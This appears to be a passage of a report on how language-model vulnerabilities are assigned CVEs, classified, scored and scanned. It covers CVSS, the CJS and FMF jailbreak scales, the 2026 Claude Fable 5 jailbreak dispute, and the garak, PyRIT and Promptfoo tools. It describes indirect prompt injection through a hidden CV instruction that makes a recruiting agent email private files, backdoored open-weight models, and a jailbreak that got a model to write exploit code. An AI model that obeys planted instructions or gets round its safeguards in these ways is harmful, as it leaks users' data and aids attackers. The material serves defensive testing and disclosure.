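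The rule has exceptions for a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective" and for a specific vulnerability in how someone has implemented it. A jailbreak that works for almost any request might qualify under either. Whether it counts as a vulnerability would then depend largely on what the developer had promised. Under the rules, physical attacks on a device don't count as vulnerabilities unless the product has a security feature, a supported claim or a policy that defends against them. By the same reasoning, a model that helps with some task has a vulnerability if its developer claimed it would never do so, but may not if the developer claimed only to have reduced the risk.

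### Whether harm needs an application

NVIDIA's point about applications is strong for agents, since a model that follows a planted instruction can't send an email unless somebody has connected it to an email account. But a model's output can be harmful by itself, as when someone runs a downloaded model and gets it to reproduce a stranger's private details from the training data, with hardly any application involved. NVIDIA recommends that builders deal with such leaks at the system level, through query monitoring or differential privacy, a mathematical method of limiting how much any one person's data can affect a result. However, developers usually apply differential privacy during training, so this remedy would often mean changing the model.

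Assigning each CVE to an application could also produce duplicates when applications share a model. If one input gets a popular model to ignore its system prompt, and a thousand applications use that model, the same flaw could receive a thousand identifiers. Each application's builder might add a filter without knowing that others had the same problem, and only the model's developer could remove the cause.

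NVIDIA would answer that all models are susceptible to attacks like this, so an identifier for each model only repeats the class of attack. That is a good argument against a CVE for "this model is open to prompt injection", which describes a type of weakness and belongs in CWE. It is less convincing if a particular input works against one model but not others, because builders could then use the identifier to learn something about the model they chose.

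The CVE Program has a rule that comes close to settling what counts as a vulnerability in a language model. It covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE identifier. If there is no secure way, they all share one.

Applied to models, the rule supports NVIDIA's position wherever a careful builder could have prevented the attack. A builder can usually stop an assistant from sending private data to strangers, for instance by removing the tool that sends it. The builder of a chatbot that only talks and must never discuss a certain subject can add a filter, but if the filter fails on the same inputs as the model, there may be no secure way to use the model for that purpose. In that case, the shared identifier should name the model.

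Even people who accept CVEs for models would have trouble counting them. A developer might train a model to resist one wording of a jailbreak but leave it open to a paraphrase. It's hard to say whether the two wordings exploit one vulnerability or two. The usual test is whether someone could fix them independently, but the effects of training are difficult to predict. A CNA that is uncertain should assign a single identifier, but that could lead to one very broad CVE for each model, with no clear point at which it is fixed.

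### Whose policy the attack breaks

Derczynski and colleagues claim in the garak paper that without a policy, there is no failure mode. Swearing, for example, is a failure in a bank's assistant but may be what a scriptwriter wants, so the output alone is not enough to tell whether a model has failed.

The CVE definition includes implicit policies as well as written ones. A company may have no written rule against strangers reading the chief executive's email, but everyone there would call it a failure if they did. Implicit policies work well for confidentiality, because almost all owners want the same thing, but less well for what a model may write, since owners want different things and some haven't decided.

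The model's developer and the application's builder each have their own policy, and the company that deploys the application may have a third. A scanner can record that a model produced a certain text, but someone has to decide whose policy applies before the tester can call the result a vulnerability.

### Four cases

The easiest case is the unsafe loading of a model file. Some formats, of which Python's pickle is the best known, can store executable code along with the weights. A program that loads a malicious pickle file may run the attacker's code, even if the weights are good. CWE-502, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data", covers this mistake, and NVIDIA and its critics can agree that the CVE belongs to the software that loads the file. A Metasploit-style module would also work here, because the software has a version number and the tester can see whether the code ran. The malicious file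 doesn't get its own identifier if it is general-purpose malicious code, which the CVE rules exclude.

CVE-2025-32711 identifies a flaw through which an assistant could leak mail after an indirect prompt injection. This clearly fits the CVE definition, because the attacker reads private data. It's less clear how much the identifier covers. A supplier who closes the route the data took stops the attack, but the model may still follow planted text, and an attacker may find another route. CNAs can treat what an incomplete fix leaves behind as a new vulnerability or keep it under the original identifier. A supplier could therefore end up with several CVEs for one underlying cause.

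CIRCL also lists CVE-2024-3303, a prompt injection flaw in the software development platform GitLab. It allowed an attacker to extract the contents of a private issue (a note about a bug or task). The record gives exact ranges of affected versions, such as 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5. Someone testing their own copy of GitLab can therefore check whether its version is affected, as they would for a flaw unrelated to AI.

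NVIDIA makes its exception for backdoored open-weight models, which anyone can download. In this case, the adversary has compromised a particular set of weights, and the effect is reproducible. CNAs may also, but don't have to, treat products modified to become malicious as vulnerabilities. The model is in one respect easier to identify than ordinary software, because anyone can compute a cryptographic hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the file and compare it with the one in the record. If the trigger is known, a module could test for the backdoor directly.

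People fine-tune and compress open-weight models and publish the results under new names. Each altered copy has a new fingerprint, and Vassilev and colleagues report that backdoors can survive fine-tuning. A CVE record might therefore need to cover models its author has never heard of. NVIDIA says checks on where data and models come from are often better than a CVE. Those checks help a company decide what to download, but a company already running a model derived from a compromised one needs a warning, which a CVE could provide.

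A jailbreak is hardest to classify when it works on two applications with different policies. Suppose two applications use the same model. One helps novelists and allows graphic violence, and the other helps children with their homework. The same input makes both produce the same violent scene. Under the reasoning in "garak: A Framework for Security Probing Large Language Models", only the homework application has failed. NVIDIA would presumably also place the vulnerability in that application, because its builder didn't filter the output. If the model's developer trained it to refuse such scenes, the developer may count both outputs as successful jailbreaks.

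All of these judgements can be right, because they apply different policies to the same event. A shared module could send the input to both applications and record the scene, but it couldn't include a verdict that holds for both. The MS08-067 module can include a verdict because practically no owner wants strangers to run code on their server.

### What the CVE Program and OpenAI have decided

The CVE Program's AI Working Group was formed in August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran. That December, a member of the CVE Board said limits on AI-related CVEs were urgently needed, because outside organisations might otherwise define their scope inconsistently. The group published a blog post on the subject on 18 February 2025 and then collected comments on it, according to the CVE Board's minutes from the next day.

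By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the draft focuses on problems such as unsafe loading of model files and prompt injection, and is meant to clarify when they should get CVE identifiers. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position but allows for exceptions. The Board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and saw a need for more precise guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits. The rules that took effect in August 2026 have no separate test for AI. CWE's April 2026 pages cite the February 2025 blog post, not the playbook.

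OpenAI is a CNA, and its policy is to assign CVEs for technical vulnerabilities that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data (OpenAI, 2025). It excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", including jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and asks people to report them through other channels. It generally assigns CVEs for flaws in software it distributes but not for flaws on its own servers. A jailbreak of a model that OpenAI hosts would therefore fall outside the policy both because it is a safety problem and because it is on OpenAI's servers.

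This policy is consistent and easy to apply, but OpenAI still uses the word "vulnerabilities" for the things it excludes. It treats jailbreaks as failures of safety instead of security, and the CVE definition gives it some grounds for doing so because it refers to a security policy. OpenAI's decisions may not be final, since a Root would have to make its own decision if someone publicly disclosed a flaw to which OpenAI had declined to assign a CVE number.

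### Reporting flaws that are not security flaws

Some researchers would rather build a broader reporting system than stretch CVE to cover everything. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, an established security practice, the person who finds a flaw works with the supplier to fix it. Coordinated flaw disclosure would extend this practice to other kinds of AI failure, such as biased output. Developers would define a model's scope and intent in its model card, a document that describes the model. Someone reporting a failure could then cite the developer's stated purpose for the model, which partly answers the objection that there is no failure without a policy.

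*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard format for outside researchers to report AI flaws and better ways to pass those reports to all the companies concerned. This would help when many applications share one model, since a flaw found in one may affect the others.

Flaw reports let people report a jailbreak without first deciding whether it is a vulnerability, but security teams have already built their routines around CVE identifiers. Zafran points out that if every researcher describes a data-poisoning attack differently, it is harder to write detections and set deadlines for fixes. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues for bringing new AI vulnerability standards into trusted frameworks like the CVE Program. Both companies sell security products and would benefit from consistent data, but they are probably right that a second system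 would be of limited use until existing tools could read it.

### How many CVEs concern AI

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), a study for the AISec workshop, examined about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. That is too many to read by hand, so Maugeri built an "actor-critic" system of AI agents, in which one component proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system put each CVE into one of three categories: unrelated to AI, a traditional vulnerability in the AI supply chain (the software used to build and run AI systems), or adversarial AI. It then matched the adversarial cases to the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues.

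About 1.57% of the CVEs, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Around 1,340 of these were traditional vulnerabilities in the supply chain, and around 670 were adversarial. This two-to-one ratio fits the CWE maintainers' remark that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities stem from common software mistakes. Disclosures with adversarial implications have increased since 2024, though some categories of the taxonomy remain underrepresented.

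The totals are sensitive to sorting errors. If the system had wrongly marked 1% of the unrelated CVEs as AI-related, those errors would account for about 1,260 of the 2,000.

The figures also don't measure how common attacks on models are, because the CVE list includes only what CNAs agree to number. OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks, and any other CNA with a similar policy also lowers the count. Someone who used the list to decide which attack modules to write would find many flaws in the software around models but very few of the jailbreaks that researchers publish.

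## Classifying attacks and rating their severity

Maugeri sorted adversarial CVEs using the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The same CVEs would have fallen into different categories under another taxonomy, and a different kind of attack might have seemed most urgent. Anyone who builds an attack tool also has to choose a taxonomy, because users want hundreds of results grouped under a few headings. Users also want to know which results are serious, but the usual severity score for software works badly for jailbreaks.

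### What the four main schemes sort

OWASP's Top 10 ranks categories of risk. According to the Resilient Cyber newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, prompt injection, which leads the 2026 list, also came first in the 2023 and 2025 editions. But a category's high rank doesn't show how serious a particular flaw is, since a prompt injection that makes a chatbot talk in rhyme belongs to the same category as one that leaks a company's mail.

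MITRE, the non-profit behind CWE, also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of how adversaries attack AI systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of what intruders do in ordinary networks. ATLAS groups attack techniques by tactic, which is the adversary's goal at one step of an attack, such as gaining access or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and the same technique can appear under several tactics.

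Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Someone with a copy of the weights, for example, knows far more about the model than someone who can only send messages to a hosted version. Derczynski and colleagues consider the 2024 edition more useful for analysing risks than for auditing a model. This seems right, because a scanner can record what a model outputs, but an analyst has to assume what a future attacker will want and know.

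The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open non-profit archive, collects reports of failures in particular systems. Each report includes evidence and tags from AVID's own taxonomy, which distinguishes failures of security, ethics and performance. Users of garak can upload findings to AVID directly from a scan.

A candidate could hide an instruction in a CV that makes the recruiter's application email other candidates' CVs to a stranger. All four schemes have a category for this attack.

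| Scheme | What it sorts | Where the CV attack belongs |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | Risks to an application | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency |
| MITRE ATLAS | An adversary's tactics and techniques | Indirect prompt injection, then exfiltration through the agent's tools |
| NIST taxonomy | Attacks, by stage, goal, capability and knowledge | Indirect prompt injection of a deployed system, by someone who controls a document it reads, to compromise privacy |
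| AVID | Reports of failures in particular systems | A report on the recruiter's application, tagged as a security failure |

The attack fits three OWASP categories because prompt injection is the candidate's method, disclosure is the result, and excessive agency is the design decision that let the application send the email. A tool that allows only one OWASP category per module would omit two of these facts.

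If the hidden line were an instruction to recommend the candidate instead, the technique in ATLAS would still be indirect prompt injection, but the attacker's goal in the NIST taxonomy would change from compromising privacy to violating integrity. Metasploit keeps exploits and payloads in separate, reusable modules. If a tool for language models does the same, it can classify an exploit by goal only after the tester has chosen a payload.

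The schemes also cover some attacks and harms poorly. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which promotes Cisco's own scheme, finds ATLAS and the OWASP lists weak on agents, the life cycle of a system, and harmful content that causes or results from an attack. It also points out that NIST doesn't claim its terms and definitions are exhaustive.

### How regrouping changes the results of a scan

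A garak report can group the results of one scan by OWASP's Top 10, AVID's taxonomy or Language Model Risk Cards, an earlier scheme from Derczynski and others. The garak paper warns that the choice of grouping changes the top-level results and where failures are concentrated, and advises users to choose a taxonomy that suits the target's context.

In a hypothetical example, four probes each send a model the same number of prompts, and the report gives each category the average failure rate of its probes.

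| What the probe tests | Failure rate | Category by method | Category by result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding the builder's instructions | 70% | Injection | Unwanted text |
| Covertly sending out a conversation | 10% | Injection | Loss of private data |
| Replaying training text | 50% | Memorisation | Loss of private data |
| Continuing a slur | 30% | Harmful content | Unwanted text |

Grouping the attacks by method makes memorisation look worst at 50%, followed by injection at 40% and harmful content at 30%. Grouping them by result makes unwanted text look worst at 50%, with loss of private data last at 30%. Replaying training text is the worst category in the first report but part of the best category in the second, even though the model gave the same answers. A manager who reads only the headings might spend the whole budget on the wrong problem.

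The results for individual probes don't change. Below the top level, garak lists the probes from most to least successful, and this list is a safer guide than the category averages. Derczynski and colleagues also suggest imagining a grid with attack strategies along one axis and potential vulnerabilities along the other. A single list of categories has to merge the cells of that grid by row or by column, and either way it hides some differences.

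A category with no results or few failures can also mislead. The garak paper says the tool doesn't cover security problems in the wider system, such as code execution or poor access control. A garak report grouped by the OWASP categories could therefore make excessive agency look like a minor problem because few probes tested for it.

### What CVSS measures

The standard way to rate a software vulnerability is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives it a score from 0 to 10. The base metrics describe the flaw itself, regardless of where the software is installed. In version 3.1, which many CVE records still use, four metrics describe how hard the flaw is to exploit: how close the attacker has to get (anywhere on the internet is the worst case), how complex the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether someone else has to act, such as by opening a file.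 Three more rate the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. The eighth, scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component.

Each answer stands for a number. When the damage doesn't spread, the calculation is:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction
- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]
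- Base score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. If the impact is zero, the score is zero.

The attack on the recruiter's application fits this fairly well. The candidate attacks over the network (0.85), the attack isn't complex (0.77), the candidate needs no privileges (0.85), and the recruiter has to ask for the CVs to be sorted (0.62), so exploitability is about 2.84. High damage to confidentiality (0.56) and none to integrity or availability give an impact of about 3.60. The base score is 6.5, which is medium on the CVSS scale.

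CVSS has almost no way to represent an attack's chance of success. Complexity is rated either low or high, and high means that the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. If an assessor counts the model's unpredictability as such a condition, the score falls to 5.3, whether the model obeys the hidden line half the time or once in a thousand attempts. Version 4.0, published in 2023, adds another two-valued metric that can reflect the need for repeated attempts, but it doesn't record a success rate either.

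A bigger gap is that the formula ignores what an attack lets people do. Suppose a user jailbreaks a chatbot and gets it to write code for breaking into someone else's server. The chatbot has lost no data and is still running, so one assessor might find no damage to its confidentiality, integrity or availability, and would have to give a score of 0. Another might argue that the forbidden output slightly damages the system's integrity, which gives 5.3 if the attack is simple and needs no account or help from anyone else. But the same reasoning also gives 5.3 to a jailbreak that produces a rude poem.

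CVSS doesn't count affected applications either. Under its user guide, assessors score a flaw in a shared library by assuming a reasonable worst case among the programs that use it. A flaw in a model used by a thousand applications could get the same score as a flaw in a model used by only one.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks became a political problem. Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. It put Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, on general release. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either version. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed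 some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the Washington think tank CNAS published while the ban was in force, the government's position was that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak. CNAS says the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. The Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение reports in *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ* that senior White House officials gave Politico their account of the dispute. They said officials considered the vulnerability critical and demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused because he thought the flaws were limited. Both sides later agreed that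 the government had no clear way to assess such incidents, and Anthropic sent researchers to the Commerce Department to help develop one.

The partner was Amazon, but the accounts of its researchers' findings come from others. Anthropic says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. CNAS says researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and that the results were apparently useful for cyberattacks. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that Amazon presented an exercise in attacking software as a request to repair it.

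Anthropic at first called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had only verbal evidence. After reviewing the report with the government and Amazon for two weeks, it wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. As a safety margin, Anthropic had set Fable 5's filters, which it calls classifiers, to refuse many requests that were probably harmless. It says Amazon's technique got through only this margin and reached routine defensive work.

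Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they didn't already have. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered the vulnerabilities in the report, so they don't show what a more determined user could have got with the same technique. Techzine agrees that the jailbreak was "minor" at most, but admits that it knows few of the specifics. Officials seem to have worried that someone had got past the safeguards of a model with exceptional hacking skills, while Anthropic seems to have cared about which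 skills the jailbreak had unlocked.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic proposed four criteria for rating jailbreaks when it announced Fable 5's return. In July it published a draft scale based on them, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

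| Criterion | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they have | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth: how many offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
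| Ease of weaponisation: how much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak that is hard to operate can still produce something that would impress a professional hacker. If a jailbreak produces many answers and most are wrong, its capability gain is lower because the attacker needs expert knowledge to pick out the correct ones.

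An assessor adds up the four scores to get an initial level. If the score for capability gain is zero, the assessment ends at CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the initial level but never lower it. They may raise it, for example, if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, if there is no quick fix, or if combining the jailbreak with another known one makes both worse.

The scale covers two of the things CVSS leaves out. Capability gain measures what the jailbreak unlocks, and ease of weaponisation accounts for the chance of success, since an unreliable technique needs more retries. The scale doesn't count the applications a technique works in, because breadth refers to the tasks it works on.

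Two hypothetical jailbreaks show how the scoring works. The first is a published technique that works immediately on almost any request, but the jailbroken model is no better at hacking than free tools. The capability gain is 0, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though it defeats the model's safeguards completely.

A small team finds the second jailbreak after months of work and reports it privately. With skilled prompting, the jailbreak gets a model to find one serious and previously unknown flaw in software that millions of people use. An assessor might give it 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 1 for ease of weaponisation and 0 for discoverability. The total of 5 is low for something so dangerous because the other three scores are low. The power to raise the level is meant for cases like this, so the final rating depends more on judgement than on the total. The draft gives almost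 exactly this example.

If someone then publishes the second technique, its discoverability goes from 0 to the full score. If a developer packages it as a module that anyone can run, its ease of weaponisation goes up too. A jailbreak's severity can therefore rise when someone adds it to an open attack tool, even though the technique and the model stay the same. Publishing a Metasploit module also makes a flaw more dangerous in practice, but it doesn't change the CVSS base score.

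Severity can also fall over time. In Anthropic's example, someone jailbreaks a model into finding Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. The draft assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been severe then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0. A rating therefore means little without its date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison, so a module that carries a rating should store both.

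The scale applies only to cyberattacks, so it has no rating for a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic also excludes techniques for revealing a system prompt, because it publishes its own system prompts and sees no cybersecurity risk in them. The monitoring product REMS has a CVE record for revealing its system prompt. The two decisions are compatible because companies can have different policies on secrecy.

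### Other scores for AI vulnerabilities

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is now at version 0.8. According to Resilient Cyber, it covers jailbreaks, model manipulation, data poisoning and agents that pursue the wrong goals, and focuses first on OWASP's list of core security risks for agents. Its drafts start from a CVSS score and adjust it for features of the agent, such as its autonomy and the tools it can use.

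AIVSS therefore suits the attack on the recruiter's application, where the email tool largely determines the damage. CJS better suits cases where a user jailbreaks a model to attack somebody else, since there may be no agent to examine. A tool that ran both kinds of attack would probably need both scores, and it couldn't sensibly combine them in one ranking.

The Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, an older score from the bug bounty programme 0DIN, includes the number of affected systems. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* describes the framework's formula for comparing jailbreak tactics, which counts how many vendors and models a tactic affects. The formula does not count the applications that use each model, and 0DIN has no easy way of knowing that number.

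CNAS proposes that the US government judge jailbreaks by universality, depth, "unlocks" and diffusion. All but depth resemble Anthropic's criteria. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works for only one reply or lasts through a long conversation or a long task by an agent. Anthropic's draft doesn't score this separately, though a jailbreak that fails after one reply is much less useful to someone planning a multi-step attack.

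### Whether developers should rate their own models

The Fable 5 episode also shows why people might distrust a developer's ratings. If Anthropic's test results are right, Amazon's technique would score zero or close to it for capability gain, and a zero would make it CJS-0. Anthropic wrote the scale, ran the tests and had a product off the market during the dispute. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a framework owned by the companies whose models it rates will have a credibility problem, and would prefer that an organisation such as OWASP own it. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS.

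Anthropic could reply that it is writing the scale with partners, including the company that reported the jailbreak. It has also invited criticism of the draft and opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks. Software companies often score their own CVEs. AIVSS's founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the work to OWASP wouldn't remove the companies' influence.

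These replies defend the scale's wording better than they defend how a company would apply it. The rule against lowering a level doesn't help much if the developer can simply choose a low score for capability gain. Yet outsiders can't easily score it themselves, since they may not be allowed to test the model without its safeguards and so can't tell how much capability a jailbreak has released. CNAS's proposal deals with this more directly by having CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry and assess its severity. The government would then be judging a dispute in which it had taken a side, but at least two parties would have to produce evidence.

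A rating also doesn't guarantee that a developer will act on it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* notes that Anthropic has an open reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks but a restricted one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It suggests that outside pressure explains the difference better than severity does.

### Whether a score needs deployment context

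Resilient Cyber also objects that the same jailbreak is a very different event in a customer service chatbot than in a model that can change a company's production systems by itself. *Explained*, Kumari's article in Business Standard, reports that Microsoft, too, wants people to judge incidents by their consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by technique alone.

CVSS has had the same problem for years. It lets organisations adjust a base score for their own circumstances, but the newsletter Resilient Cyber says most don't, and for a long time US federal agencies set deadlines for fixes largely by the base score. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that policy with a decision procedure called SSVC. The newsletter criticises base scores for ignoring whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, whether the affected system is exposed, and whether attackers can automate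 the attack.

Another supplement, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE within 30 days. It can't score most jailbreaks because they have no CVE identifier.

A defender of CJS can answer that context matters less for the attacks it rates. Someone who jailbreaks Fable 5 to write an exploit needs only an account, and the victim may never have used the model, so there is no deployment at the victim's end to consider. The objection is correct for prompt injection, where the harm depends on the application. The recruiter would learn almost nothing from a CJS level about the risk from a hostile CV.

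People may still use the number for the wrong purpose, as they did with CVSS. A company that sees "CJS-0" in a scan report could easily conclude that its own agent is safe, when the assessor only decided that hackers had gained nothing new.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" to it, but does not confirm that Anthropic helped write the FMF version. The FMF framework scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood, and together they give a final rating from low to critical.

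In the FMF's version, capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the remaining scores. This should reduce the problem with adding scores, because a trivial jailbreak can't become critical just because it is easy and well known. A gain of 3 means the jailbroken model is about as capable as it would be with no safeguards, so outsiders will still have trouble checking the highest ratings. The top score for scope requires the technique to work, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware.

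The FMF stresses that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and that developers should handle such cases through their ordinary policies and the usual cybersecurity ratings. Its members include the largest American developers, so the framework is more likely to become common practice than a scale from Anthropic alone. It is still a proposal, which the FMF is testing on different jailbreaks. The FMF is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

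## How scanners for language models are built

Rating a jailbreak requires running it and recording what the model did. Three widely used open-source tools, garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo, do for language models roughly what scanners such as Nessus do for conventional software. Each sends inputs to a target (the model, application or agent under test), evaluates the outputs and saves the results.

The tools differ mainly in how much the tester has to build. garak has a library of ready-made tests that run from the command line. PyRIT supplies parts that a red team assembles into its own attacks in Python. With Promptfoo, a developer describes the application and its tests in a configuration file.

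| Tool | Owner or main developer | Latest release | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA, with outside contributors | 0.17.1, 16 October 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | 1.1.0, 4 September 2026 | MIT |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 0.125.1, 25 October 2026 | MIT |

The release details come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which took them from GitHub on 9 November. Promptfoo began as an open-source framework for evaluating prompts and grew into a commercial testing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). On 9 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI "coworkers", once the deal was final. The evidence that the deal has since closed is Agent Security Index's November description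 of Promptfoo as "now part of OpenAI".

All three tools come from companies that sell AI models or the chips that run them. The tools' code is open, so a sceptical tester can at least see how a test works and change it.

### The parts of garak

An adapter, which garak calls a generator, is the code that lets a tool send inputs to any target and read its outputs. According to garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, the generator handles authentication, connections and waiting when a server is busy, so the other parts only have to deal with text going in and out. For a web application, the tester can often fill in a template instead of writing code. garak's documentation describes a template that gives the application's address, marks where the input goes in the request, and names the response field that holds the answer.

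A probe is a module that sends inputs to a target to try to reveal one kind of failure. One garak probe tests whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist, because an attacker could publish malware under the invented name. According to garak's *Writing a Probe*, an author should declare the probe's source, its goal, the behaviour it tries to elicit and its categories in taxonomies such as OWASP's. The probe also declares its language and the judges that suit it. These declarations are garak's version of a module contract. The guide recommends citing an academic paper as the source over a blog post, and a blog post over a social media post. A Metasploit module would usually cite a CVE identifier as its source, but most jailbreaks don't have one.

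A converter, which garak calls a buff, is a reusable transformation that a tool applies to an input before sending it, such as rephrasing, translating or encoding the text. The converted inputs replace the originals in the queue, and some converters also translate the target's replies back before a judge reads them. Derczynski and colleagues wrote in 2024 that garak's probes were only in English, so a translating converter can extend all of them to other languages at once.

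A judge decides whether an output counts as a successful attack. garak calls its automatic judges detectors. The simplest detectors search for particular words, and others use trained classifiers, for instance to recognise toxic language. The detector for invented packages looks up each name in a public index, so its result for an old reply could change if somebody later publishes a package with that name.

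The harness is the code that runs attacks against targets under fixed settings and records the results. According to garak's documentation, its harness handles one probe at a time by default. It looks up the judges that the probe's author chose, runs the probe and passes the outputs to those judges. An evaluator then turns the judges' scores into passes and failures.

This division of labour lets a researcher contribute a new probe without writing an adapter or a report, and lets a tester run the probe without understanding the attack. The design works less well for testing agents. According to its documentation on probes, garak can handle several kinds of input but assesses only text output. If an agent emails a private file to a stranger and then replies "Done", a judge that checks only the reply will miss the leak.

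### A harmless test from start to finish

Suppose a company has built a document summariser and wants to know whether a document can make it reveal its private instructions. With the company's permission, a tester adds a made-up code, HERON-4417, to the system prompt. The tester then takes a report about bus routes and inserts a sentence asking for the code. The summariser fails if HERON-4417 appears in the summary.

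The code is a marker string whose only purpose is to be easy to find. Antivirus testers have long used the EICAR string in a similar way. It is harmless text that antivirus programs treat as a virus by convention, and garak has a detector for it.

garak keeps each input, and everything that happens to it, in a record called an attempt. Using the fields on garak's *attempt* page, the record for the bus report would grow like this if the tester asked for five summaries:

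| Stage | What happens | What the record gains |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Inserts the request into the report | The input, the probe's name and goal, and a note of the marker to look for; status 0 |
| Converter (optional) | Rephrases the text | The rephrased input, in place of the original |
| Adapter | Sends the report to the summariser five times | Five summaries; status 1 |
| Judge | Searches each summary for the marker | Scores of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0; status 2 |
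| Evaluator | Applies a pass mark to the scores | A separate row: four passes out of five |
| Hit log | Collects the successful attack | The input and the summary that contained the marker |

The harness never interprets the bus report. It would process a request for malware the same way, but with a different probe and judge.

garak writes all of these records, except those in the hit log, to a run log, which is a text file with one record per line. It writes each attempt when the replies arrive and again after judging, so anyone analysing the log has to check the status to avoid counting an attempt twice. The hit log is shorter and more useful to someone who has to fix the summariser.

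garak's own document tests put the string in the document instead of the system prompt. As garak's documentation explains, they combine an ordinary task, a document such as a CV, a planted instruction, and a string that the instruction tries to get the model to repeat. They work on any summariser, because the tester doesn't need access to the system prompt. The drawback is that a careful summary might warn the reader about the odd instruction and quote the string, and the judge would count this as a successful attack. A marker in the system prompt avoids the problem, since a summary can't pick it up by quoting the document.

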